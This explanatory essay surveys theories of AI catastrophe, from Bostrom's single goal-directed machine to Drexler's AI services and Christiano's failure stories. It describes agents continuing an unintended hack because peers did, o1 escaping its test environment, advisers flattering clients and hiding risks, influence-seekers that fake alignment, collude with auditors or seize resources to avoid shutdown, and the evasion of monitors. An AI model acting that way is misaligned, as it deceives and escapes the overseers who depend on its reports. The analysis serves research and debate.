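# AI catastrophe from networks of systems, firms and institutions

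## Two places to look for the danger: one agent or a whole network

AI safety researchers use "AI catastrophe" to mean harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the worry to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the purpose they really want. Much of the later writing also focuses on the machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who discuss losing control of AI usually have in mind a takeover by a very capable system with the wrong aims. Other researchers look for the danger in the interactions among many AI systems, companies and governments, none of which need have bad aims.

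### A single machine with the wrong goal

The older picture starts from a goal-directed agent, which is a system that researchers model as having its own aims and choosing actions to achieve them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential statement of this picture in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any end, including endlessly calculating the digits of pi, so a machine would not come to share human values just by becoming more intelligent.

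According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal. Bostrom names five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering papers on the idea.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips, which looks harmless. Once it has made them, there is still a small chance that it miscounted or that one of the clips fails the specification. Another check lowers that chance a little. If checking uses up nothing the machine values, another check is always better than stopping, and more resources allow more checks. A modest goal therefore doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. To the machine, humans are physical material or a possible threat to its plan, so it can have reason to remove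 them without any hostility.

A machine could acquire a bad goal without anyone intending it. Developers cannot write down everything that people care about, so during training they reward a stand-in, which can differ from what people actually want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects some small examples. Designers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, hoarded keys and ignored the chests.

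Whether a machine that seeks power could end up in charge depends on its rivals as well as its goals. If the first superintelligence (a system whose reasoning far exceeds any human's) appears before it has a serious rival, it might gain a decisive advantage and shape the future to suit its goals. Bostrom allows that agents competing with others of similar power may not benefit from grabbing more resources, and that having several superintelligences complicates the argument in ways nobody yet fully understands.

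The model still has strong adherents. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long concerned with extinction from AI, calls for a halt to all AI development until researchers solve the alignment problem, roughly how to get AI systems to act as people intend. Thorstad, a critic of the model, accepts that power would be useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Agents have several goals and do not sacrifice all the others to one of them. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but does not rob banks. A catastrophe also requires agents that pursue power far enough to disempower humanity for good, which is a much stronger claim than the usual arguments support.

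Thorstad adds that language models already understand why one should not, for example, cure cancer quickly by giving everyone tumours to experiment on. OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected that plan when he proposed it. This part of the case is weaker, because a model's answer in conversation is poor evidence of how it will act on a task. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond what anyone had intended but carried on. One noted that the task was impossible and added: "peers doing it. We should continue".

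Joining a hacking attack to finish a task is far from seeking permanent control of humanity, so Thorstad's main point still holds. But when the agent explained its conduct, it referred to the other agents around it, and a theory of one machine and its goals has no obvious place for that.

### Agency spread across a network

Anthropologists, cognitive scientists and sociologists have used this kind of explanation for longer. They call it distributed agency when the power to bring about outcomes belongs to an arrangement of people, machines, firms and rules rather than to any one of them.

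Edwin Hutchins, who studied how people think at work, developed a well-known example on the navigation bridges of US Navy ships in the 1980s. One person can track a ship's position in open water, but near a harbour the calculations may be too much for anyone alone, and a team takes over. Seifert and Hutchins describe the routine in *Learning from Error*. Observers aim telescopic sights at landmarks and read each landmark's direction, or bearing, as three digits. The bearing may be nothing more than those digits to the observer. A plotter turns them back into a direction and draws it as a line on the chart, and the ship is where the lines cross.

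The team plots three lines, although two would be enough to give a position, because the third exposes errors. Two lines will normally cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong, so a misread digit would produce a false position that looked sound. With three lines, accurate bearings almost meet at a point and leave a small triangle, while a bad one makes the triangle larger, and the plotter sees it. Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculating and watches how the others do it. Seifert and Hutchins found that these teams made errors at a surprisingly high rate but caught and corrected virtually all of them, so anyone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected many mistakes.

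No single member of the team fixed the ship's position. The observers had numbers, the plotter had numbers from other people, and the reliability came from the way they passed the work between them. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, concludes more generally that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowledge of their members alone. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reconstructs a case in which a large ship lost an important piece of navigational equipment to an engineering breakdown while entering harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a new division of labour that worked. Much of it came about without anyone reflecting on it, as each person adapted to what looked like the job at hand, and on Hutchins's account the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

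Such group properties can be bad. Observers who treat a bearing as just digits pass on errors they would notice if they thought of it as a direction. Hutchins also ran computer simulations of communicating groups and concluded that more communication is not always better.

The relational account of agency, which is more general, holds that what a thing can do depends on its connections to other things as well as its inner properties. Three digits from a telescopic sight help to steer a warship only because there is a chart, a plotter and an officer to act on them. The French sociologist Bruno Latour took this idea furthest. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* he rejects both slogans in the American gun debate, that guns kill people and that people kill people. Someone who meant only to injure an enemy may, with a gun in hand, want to kill. Latour argues that the actor is then the citizen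 and the gun together. He makes the same point about aviation when he writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies", since flight takes airports and launch pads as well as aircraft.

This approach is called actor-network theory. According to the introductory note to Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, it requires only the belief that artefacts often play a part comparable to people's in how things turn out, not that machines think or decide as people do. A reader can accept what Hutchins reports from the ship and still object to treating guns and gunmen alike. Here it helps to separate the elements of agency. The studies collected in Enfield's *Distributed Agency* (2017) treat intentionality, causality, flexibility and accountability as the key elements, and trace how the relations between them are spread across people and things. One person or thing need not have all four.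 On the ship, the whole team helps cause the ship's movement, but one person, the conning officer, remains responsible for it. *Agency in State Agencies* (2017), a chapter in the same collection, suggests that bureaucracy may be the prime example of distributed agency, because action there passes back and forth between individuals and the collective.

Some researchers now describe AI in these terms, focusing mostly on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with a good deal of autonomy. Saleh and Paprzycki (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, treat the behaviour of such systems as a joint product of algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) applies actor-network theory to groups of AI agents and concludes that deviant outcomes of their interactions are explained by the whole network, not only by what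 a programmer intended.

### How many powers, whose intentions, what kind of cause

A unipolar scenario is a future with a single dominant actor, while a multipolar scenario has several powerful actors, each equipped with AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the terms this way in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The extreme unipolar case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A machine that took over the world would be a singleton, but a world government could be one too. The number of powers therefore doesn't determine how each of them acts. A world government would be an enormous network of offices, and a multipolar world might contain several goal-directed machines of the kind Bostrom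 describes.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines alignment more narrowly than the loose definition above. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, he calls an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants but may still get it wrong. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano calls this property intent alignment. Another name for it is one-to-one alignment, because it concerns one system and the one person or body it works for.

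Intent alignment leaves many risks unresolved. Two rival firms might each own a perfectly loyal system and still drive each other into a race neither wants. Großmann says more generally that alignment does not compose, meaning that systems that are each aligned can form a harmful collective, and an aligned collective can still do harm once it interacts with people, institutions and shifting incentives.

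Harm of this sort is a structural risk, which arises from the situation actors are in and not from an accident or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts habitually sorted AI dangers into misuse, where people apply AI unethically, and accidents, where systems behave in unintended ways. Both categories direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, the bad user or the faulty system, and to what would have happened if that one agent had behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the level of risk would hardly have changed. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

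Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but this interpretation does not depend on any trains malfunctioning. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear strategy. If it made missiles and submarines easier to track, states might fear for their ability to retaliate and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

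Structure also shapes what happens to AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

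Dafoe also co-wrote a later Google DeepMind paper with a stricter definition, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper counts a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it. The Uber crash hardly meets this definition, because the brake would have prevented it, though the structure explains why somebody turned the brake off. The paper leaves structural risks out of its plan because each tends to need its own remedy, often new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to supply.

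Direct evidence is also scarce. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, calls the structural risks of such agents mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. The scenarios that follow from the network picture are mostly arguments about where present pressures lead, so their strength depends on whether the mechanisms they describe are plausible.

### Six scenarios and three questions

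Both pictures can describe the same event. Critch compares them to chemistry and biology as descriptions of the human body, and notes that they suggest different remedies: giving every agent strong preferences against harming humanity, or relieving the competitive pressure on all of them. People could also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and disruption alone could take that ability away.

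Yet one could also draw hope from the network picture. If AI acts only through networks that include people and institutions, those people and institutions can restrain it. They could achieve containment, which means keeping AI's effects within limits that human institutions set and can revise.

Whether a network is dangerous depends on what kind it is. Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services are a growing collection of services, each limited to a task, that replace the single general machine. Christiano describes a two-part failure in which society chases measurable targets and AI systems come to seek influence. In Critch's production web, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need people. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation in them. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk,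 many smaller harms weaken society until a shock breaks it. Finally, AI agents in a market could collude, or could together develop abilities that none has alone. The questions for each are where the fault lies, what drives the process and what could stop it.

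## Comprehensive AI services: general intelligence as an industry, not a mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed the idea of comprehensive AI services at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from what AI developers supply and objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind. A translation program, a speech recogniser and the planning software in a self-driving car each perform a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler calls such tasks services. Rohin Shah's summary and critique (2019), also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines the term more precisely: a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

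A collection of services becomes general once it includes the service of developing new ones, because it can then build a system for a task that no existing service covers. Drexler therefore uses "comprehensive" to mean what "general" means in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that can handle any intellectual task a human can. An economy is similarly general, since it can produce almost anything even though no single firm can.

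### Research that speeds itself up

The mathematician I. J. Good did much to shape the idea of a single dangerous machine. He argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Later writers usually imagined one system rewriting itself. Drexler accepts that an explosion could happen but doesn't think it requires such a system.

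He assumes that advances in AI allow people to automate and speed up any human task, bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so AI will come to speed those up as well. The research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. By 2017 researchers were already using machine learning to find better designs for neural networks, within limits that people set. As they automate more of the jobs, each better tool helps them make the next, and progress per hour of human effort can rise without an obvious ceiling, even if no system modifies itself.

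Drexler thinks people find this hard to picture because humans learn and act with the same brain. Software developers can separate the two. They can train a system and then ship it as a fixed product, which can be highly competent without learning anything further. For example, if N self-driving cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers it N times as fast as a single car would and spreads the cost of training over all of them. Engineers can also test each new version before any car receives it.

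On this view, agents are among the products of an AI industry, but the industry doesn't need them to advance. Drexler argues that before a machine could improve itself enough to threaten anyone, it would have to be very good at building AI systems. Its developers would have that capability first, and could use it for ordinary development with the parts open to inspection. Putting the whole process inside one autonomous machine would be extra work, and he doesn't see what it would add. This is an argument about what sensible developers would do, and it doesn't show that all developers will do it.

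### Why many services need not add up to one agent

Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue for a limit on his instrumental convergence thesis. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve small goals too. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the current sentence. More knowledge of history or chemistry would improve its translations without giving it a reason to acquire resources, because the intermediate goals Bostrom lists help only an agent whose goals extend into the future.

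Bostrom's paperclip machine never stops checking its work because it loses nothing by continuing, whereas a service has a budget and a deadline. Developers who optimise a service for speed and economy will remove whatever doesn't help with the task, so its components will have, as Drexler puts it, "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

Some people believe this is impossible because, in their view, a theorem proves that any rational system must behave like a goal-directed agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices under uncertainty meet certain consistency conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

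Drexler replies that the theorem's conditions are easy to satisfy. A system satisfies them if it never does anything, if it is indifferent between all outcomes, or if it acts only once and so has no chance to contradict itself. A translation system can count as perfectly rational in this sense without having any goals for the wider world.

A group of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. Suppose two systems each choose between holding back and pushing ahead. If both hold back, each scores 3, and if both push ahead, each scores 1. If only one pushes ahead, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each does better by pushing ahead whatever the other does, so both push ahead and end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A single agent that cared about both scores would never choose that outcome. Drexler adds that a client who distrusts one service can ask its competitor, which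 wouldn't help if the two were really a single agent.

This example shows that a collection of services need not act as one agent. It doesn't rule out that some collection will, and Drexler counts accidental agents as a real concern. He welcomes rivalry between services because it keeps them from acting as one, but the same scores also fit a more worrying rivalry, the race between firms with loyal AI systems.

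Drexler accepts that Bostrom's intermediate goals would reappear in an economy full of AI services. He calls them tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. Useful software survives because people keep it running, firms gain resources by selling things, and competition improves technology. He observes that the world economy already tends towards all of these goals, and that it would be a mistake to credit it with a will. But he spends little time on the possibility that such an economy can still drift somewhere people would hate.

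### Designing a bridge with services

Drexler works through engineering design as an example because it has the features that worry people about powerful AI. A design system needs a detailed model of the world, makes plans, and communicates with the humans who will carry them out.

Suppose a city wants a new bridge. One service talks to the officials and turns their sketches and wishes into a rough description. Another converts the description into a technical specification, including constraints nobody thought to mention. A third proposes designs, and others simulate each one and score it against the specification. This cycle repeats many times. A library stores parts of earlier designs for reuse. Other services screen the best candidates for hazards and compare them with rival designs. The officials approve one, and experience with the finished bridge informs later versions of the design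 services.

None of these services has the task of getting the bridge built. The proposing service scores well when its designs meet the specification, and the testing services score well when their predictions are accurate. Human approval also slows the work less than it might seem, because finding out what the city wants is part of designing its bridge. Drexler would give the officials a model trained on records of how people have reacted to past actions and events, which they could use to identify designs that people are likely to object to. A single general machine would have to do all the same work, but where people couldn't see it.

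The officials might still fall for a persuasive proposal. Drexler's remedy is for developers to score the adviser only on v, the expected value of the results if the client accepts its advice, so that it gains nothing by manipulating the client. An adviser scored on actual results, with rejected advice counted as worth nothing, would instead maximise p × v, where p is the probability that the client accepts. It can then gain by flattering the client or hiding risks, both of which raise p.

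The mathematics is sound, but customers may not choose the honest adviser. Drexler concedes that when developers compete for demand, the most popular systems may be the most seductive, just as the news stories that get the most attention are often false.

### Checkers, overseers and people in charge

The bridge is safe only if the testers don't collude with the proposers. Some safety researchers have argued that superintelligent systems would cooperate against the people using them, so using one to check another would be useless. Drexler answers that collusion needs particular conditions, and that it is hard among many dissimilar actors with opposed objectives when each acts once, sees little of what the others do and can wreck the scheme by defecting.

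Designers have ordinary reasons to choose the second arrangement, since several proposers produce better answers than one and several critics catch more mistakes. A frozen copy that starts each problem with no memory of the last cannot collude by trading favours. Adding more untrustworthy systems can then make the whole more trustworthy, much as the third bearing on Hutchins's navy ships exposed errors in the other two.

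Drexler's argument depends on the AI systems not all making the same mistake. He shows that people could build groups of AI systems that resist collusion, but groups built for other purposes may lack the features that make this possible. For example, the agents in the hacking incident that METR investigated could see what their peers were doing. Pricing programs in a market also interact repeatedly and track each other's prices, and experiments have found that such programs can learn to collude.

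Competition might also tempt developers to take people out of the research process to speed it up. Drexler distinguishes participation from guidance and monitoring. Participants carry out steps inside the research loop and can slow it down. People who guide the research set objectives and judge results, while those who monitor it watch the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of the finished components, so that somebody can step in. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the loop, so a very fast research process could still include them.

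Drexler makes this claim only for basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, whose products don't affect the world until someone builds an application with them. Applications need much more human involvement. This division works as long as research systems don't interact with the outside world and the monitors can understand what a fast loop produces. He leaves it to later researchers to design the monitoring.

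Drexler expects competition to lead people to give machines the fastest decisions, such as those in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where a person has no time to think. In strategy, quality matters more than speed and the stakes are higher. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a leader to choose from, by gut feeling if time is short. American planners spent decades writing and revising their nuclear strategy, even though it provides for a very swift counterstrike. Drexler adds that senior people like to keep their authority and will probably do so unless somebody more powerful removes them.

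This argument is persuasive at least about the formal authority of presidents and chief executives. But a leader who only chooses among options proposed by a machine may have little influence over events. Together, the many small decisions that people hand over could also determine the direction of a company or country, no matter who approves its strategy. The argument for gradual disempowerment reaches the opposite conclusion about how competition affects human control.

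### A forecast that doubles as advice

Drexler thinks the services model has its own dangers. Services that can build anything could build a dangerous autonomous agent, and they would also strengthen criminals and other bad actors. Lawful uses can threaten jobs, privacy or military security. He sees enormous scope for AI products that please the people they harm. Early examples are addictive games and comfortable filter bubbles. Linked services could also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He thinks the hardest problems may come from people who deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. He finds no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build AGI unless others actively prevent it.

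How much safety to expect from the model depends on whether it is read as a description of AI development or a prescription for it. Drexler means both. He says AI development already produces services and could continue to do so up to a superintelligent level. He also says developers should deliberately keep to this pattern because it gives them stable components and competing checkers.

Drexler's description of AI as services gives little assurance of safety by itself, since a world full of AI services could also contain reckless agents. The safeguards work only where people adopt them. Drexler expects adoption to be easy because he believes the safe way to build AI is also the efficient way. He proposes guidelines that codify existing good practice and place little burden on researchers. If agents turn out to be more profitable than services, such light guidelines will not keep developers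 from building agents.

### Do agents beat tools?

Safety researchers often use "tool AI" for a system that only supplies information or predictions and leaves people to act on them. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that such tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less economically valuable than agents that act on their own. Tools are less economically valuable because their owners have to pay someone to approve and carry out each step.

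The claim about intelligence is more surprising, but Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) suggests one reason to take it seriously. People and animals choose where to direct their attention, and people also choose which books to read and which part of a problem to tackle first. Alexander wonders whether AI systems that can make such choices will eventually outperform systems that cannot.

*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about planning. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool act.

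Shah bases his doubt on the history of machine learning. Engineers used to build vision and language systems out of separate parts, then found that one network trained on the whole task worked better. He agrees that services will come before general agents, because services need less computing power, but he expects a single general agent to beat them at most tasks once somebody can build one.

Drexler can accept much of this. His services may include agents, and developers may train any one of them on its whole task in a single run. An agent that plans a holiday within a fixed budget and then stops is still providing a service. Branwen's argument gives people a reason to want many such agents, but much less reason to want one agent that does everything and has open-ended goals, which Drexler says has no compelling value. Defenders of tools can add that a modern system gets much of its intelligence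 from learning to predict a fixed body of data, which involves no action.

The harder problem for Drexler is that a bounded task doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model was trying to complete its assigned task, so the case isn't evidence that it had ambitions of its own, but it used means outside the limits its testers had set even though the task was narrow. Drexler's boundaries have to restrict the means as well as the goal, and optimising for the task may weaken them if breaking out is the quickest way to finish.

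Shah also thinks learning and acting are less securely separated than Drexler suggests. A system with external memory could learn or plan during use, even if its developers have frozen everything inside it.

### Building an agent out of services

Even if most people had no use for a general agent, one person might still build one. Drexler answers that services will come first and give everyone else time to prepare. Teams of superintelligent services could rehearse attacks and defences against each other. Governments could then deploy security systems with far greater resources than any rogue agent and keep watch for physical threats. Drexler calls this unopposed preparation, and he thinks people who had prepared this way could live alongside superintelligent agents that did not share their values.

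Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, asked in the discussion under Shah's summary where the time for preparation would come from. If services can design almost anything, somebody can use them to design an agent, or make one by connecting a planning service to several others, so services and agents would arrive almost together. Shah suggested that Drexler would not expect such an agent to be much more capable than the services around it, so its owner could not use it to take over the world. Dai answered that, if so, Drexler would hardly need to discuss special defences against agents.

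Shah also suggested that an agent with very long-term plans might need a conceptual breakthrough that services do not, because existing methods produced systems that optimise over a limited period. He admitted that he didn't really know why he had this intuition, and he agreed that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

Dai's other example concerns bounded tasks. A planning service with no dangerous goal could finish on time and within budget, and still deliver a plan for curing cancer that involves human extinction. Shah thought this should be easier to deal with, since people and other services can examine a plan in a way they cannot examine the inside of a neural network. But somebody has to do the examining, and Dai imagined a builder in a hurry who removes the human reader and has the service write its plans for machines to carry out directly.

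Dai's objection holds if even one impatient builder has access to good services, and Drexler himself expects someone to build AGI unless others stop them. The defenders therefore need a head start, and nobody in the exchange could say how long it would be. Alexander also expects pressure to build agents, because services would be less effective, and he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees. He still finds it encouraging that capable services might exist by the time people have to contain a hostile agent.

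### The forecast after language models

In 2019 Alexander illustrated the model by noting that Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were separate AIs, and that nobody had a reason to write one program to do both jobs. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. Within a few years a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

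Drexler revisited his report after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models were very unlike anything he had foreseen. He conceded that they significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered it likely that people would build them. A model without goals of its own could readily play the role of an agent, and could propose plans for world conquest if prompted.

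He kept the rest of the model, with some justification. Developers adapt a general model to a narrow role through further training and instructions, so generality has made specialised services easier to produce. Language models also support his distinction between learning and acting, because they acquired broad knowledge from text without practising in the world. This partly answers Alexander's worry that developers might have to train broad reasoners in simulated worlds, where the reasoners could pick up an agent's drives. Developers were also using models to write training data and give feedback for other models, much as one would expect from the account of automated research.

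The products of 2025 and 2026 only partly fit the forecast. Companies sell AI as a service, and the same general model may run both a coding assistant and a research tool. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, spread over many tasks, and people still direct much of it. But the companies also compete to sell agents. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that they do so because it makes business sense and their users want it. Branwen has so far predicted what customers would pay for more accurately.

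Drexler could reply that these agents mostly take a job from a user, finish it and stop, which makes them services of a kind. But they also plan, use other software and work for long stretches without supervision, so they fall where he said the line between services and agents blurs. Persistent memory and communication between models are strictly optional, as Drexler noted in his 2023 comments, but developers have a commercial reason to supply both, because an agent that remembers its earlier work and can consult other agents is more useful to customers. Adding either feature removes one of the conditions that were supposed to make collusion difficult.

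## Christiano's two-part failure: measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

Drexler showed how an AI adviser could learn from a badly chosen score to flatter its client. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines a society in which systems with similarly flawed scores manage investments, police cities and run companies. He thinks this is a more realistic failure than the stereotype of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

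In the first part of Christiano's account, AI gets better at reaching goals that people can measure, and society slowly loses control over the rest. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence, and eventually many of them fail together. Christiano considers these the most important problems if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, and he expects them to overlap. He assumes that AI spreads widely through the economy. With fast enough progress, the same problems would arise inside a single AI lab, and the result would look more like the stereotypical AI catastrophe.

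### Fewer reported crimes, or fewer crimes

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or model Bob's behaviour and search for actions that will win his vote. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is different, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was any good. Machine learning makes it possible to try far more strategies, so it increases the advantage that easily measured goals already have over goals that are hard to measure.

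A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Christiano's examples include reported crime as a proxy for actual crime, and wealth on paper as a proxy for real control over resources. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them, so the police record 500. Better policing might prevent 100 crimes and lower the record to 450. Or the police could make reporting so difficult that only 40% of victims do it, which would lower the record to 400 without preventing any crime. Even if crime rose to 1,100, the police would record only 440, fewer than with better policing.

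The record is a reasonable guide as long as the police have few ways to influence whether people complain. A system that can search through a vast number of strategies will find more such ways. Christiano expects automated law enforcement eventually to hide its failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens into feeling safe, so surveying people about how safe they feel wouldn't fix the problem. Companies would similarly come to profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. If investors tried to use those profits to change the world, their advisers would merely convince them that they had succeeded.

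For a while people would notice such problems and improve the proxies. As the economy grew more complex, improving them would become too hard for unaided human reasoning, and people would give the job to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. A country that slowed this process would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people really would be getting richer, and the manipulation would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, so there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

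Christiano later explained that organisations with easily measured goals tend to do better than others and so come to control more resources. AI strengthens this existing tendency even if competition does not become fiercer.

### Ngo's reading of part one

The AI researcher Richard Ngo at first took part one to be about narrow systems that have no aims of their own and that people adopt under competitive pressure. He found it implausible on that reading. He argued that a system able to stop surveys and studies from revealing police failures, despite determined human opposition, would need to reason roughly as broadly as a person. It would then be a misaligned agent of the familiar kind, not a narrow program.

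Ngo also doubted that the pressure would be strong enough. The biggest technology companies have plenty of spare cash, and governments already regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller harms. He thought politicians barely optimise for anything, or they would take more of economists' advice on how to raise GDP.

Christiano replied that he had not meant to limit part one to narrow or non-agentic AI. The systems it describes understand the world and adapt their behaviour to reach goals. Humans do the trial and error, because people who don't understand how a system works can only choose it by its results. Ngo then added a note to his essay saying that he no longer fully endorsed that section and that Christiano had apparently intended something else.

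Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about training after the correction. Developers need a huge number of scores to train a system, so each score has to be quick and easy to produce. They can check a system much more carefully once it is in use. Ngo argued that a system trained only on the easy scores would not have learned to game the careful checks, so people could use those checks to catch it. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the training scores and the careful checks. Developers might collect 10,000 past examples of year-long plans, and they would look for any training method that also did well on the careful checks. He thought there was roughly an even chance that long-run results would take too many resources to train on. If Ngo is right, society keeps a source of correction that part one assumes it will lose.

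### Why a good score can hide a bad aim

Part two begins with a weakness in how developers choose systems. Training tries an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes would have reason to score well, because developers deploy the systems that do. Its score would therefore look the same as that of a system simply trying to do the job.

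Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals give a system reason to seek influence, and far fewer match what developers intend. But training changes successful systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right aims before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. This is less reassuring later in training, because if the system still understands its goal imperfectly, making it seek influence slightly more could raise its score as much as improving that understanding. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

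Testing may not remove influence-seeking. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting power. Christiano compares efforts to suppress influence-seekers to an immune system, which works only while it is more sophisticated than its targets. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, people will have to rely on other AI systems to catch influence-seekers, and training could make those systems seek influence too.

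At first the influence-seekers would mostly be useful, since being useful is how they gain influence. They might earn money for their owners or give sensible policy advice. Occasionally one would fail dramatically, as when an automated company runs off with its money or a police system seizes resources to avoid being shut down. Such failures could serve as warnings, but if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one before a large one.

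The danger grows as people depend more on automated systems, and eventually they could no longer recover if many of these systems failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade, in which a few systems go wrong, the disruption puts others in conditions that were absent from their training, and frightened people make things worse. During the cascade, influence-seeking systems have less to gain from pleasing existing institutions than from controlling what is left afterwards. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would have to do so alongside powerful systems they couldn't remove. People could also lose control quietly, for example if military leaders gave an order and found that nobody carried it out.

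One reader objected that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police each other. The world probably couldn't recover if every national leader launched a coup at once either, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Another reader pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without a strong agreement. The objector still thought that systems about as powerful as today's companies would find it hard to cause a catastrophe together against opposition, but that systems as powerful as countries would find it fairly easy. Part two is therefore much more convincing about a late stage of automation than an early one.

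### Auditing the auditors

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines a society that takes these dangers seriously. AI systems run factories, design robots and choose investments, and the economy booms. People soon cannot understand the reasons for a factory design or a military plan, so they judge them by results, such as whether a product sells or a city survives a war game.

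Some early results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In one war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from it still look good.

People respond sensibly by training the systems with heavy penalties for any fraud discovered later and using satellites to check the drones' reports. They also audit the auditors, and if someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others can see it. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year, which is much better than learning only to look good today.

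But the systems in the story still aim to prevent bad reports, and the world keeps getting harder to inspect. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and people can no longer tell whether a factory makes ordinary goods or weapons without asking another AI system. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that people who deploy an AI system now often have to understand it quite well, but that AI is likely to take over this work too.

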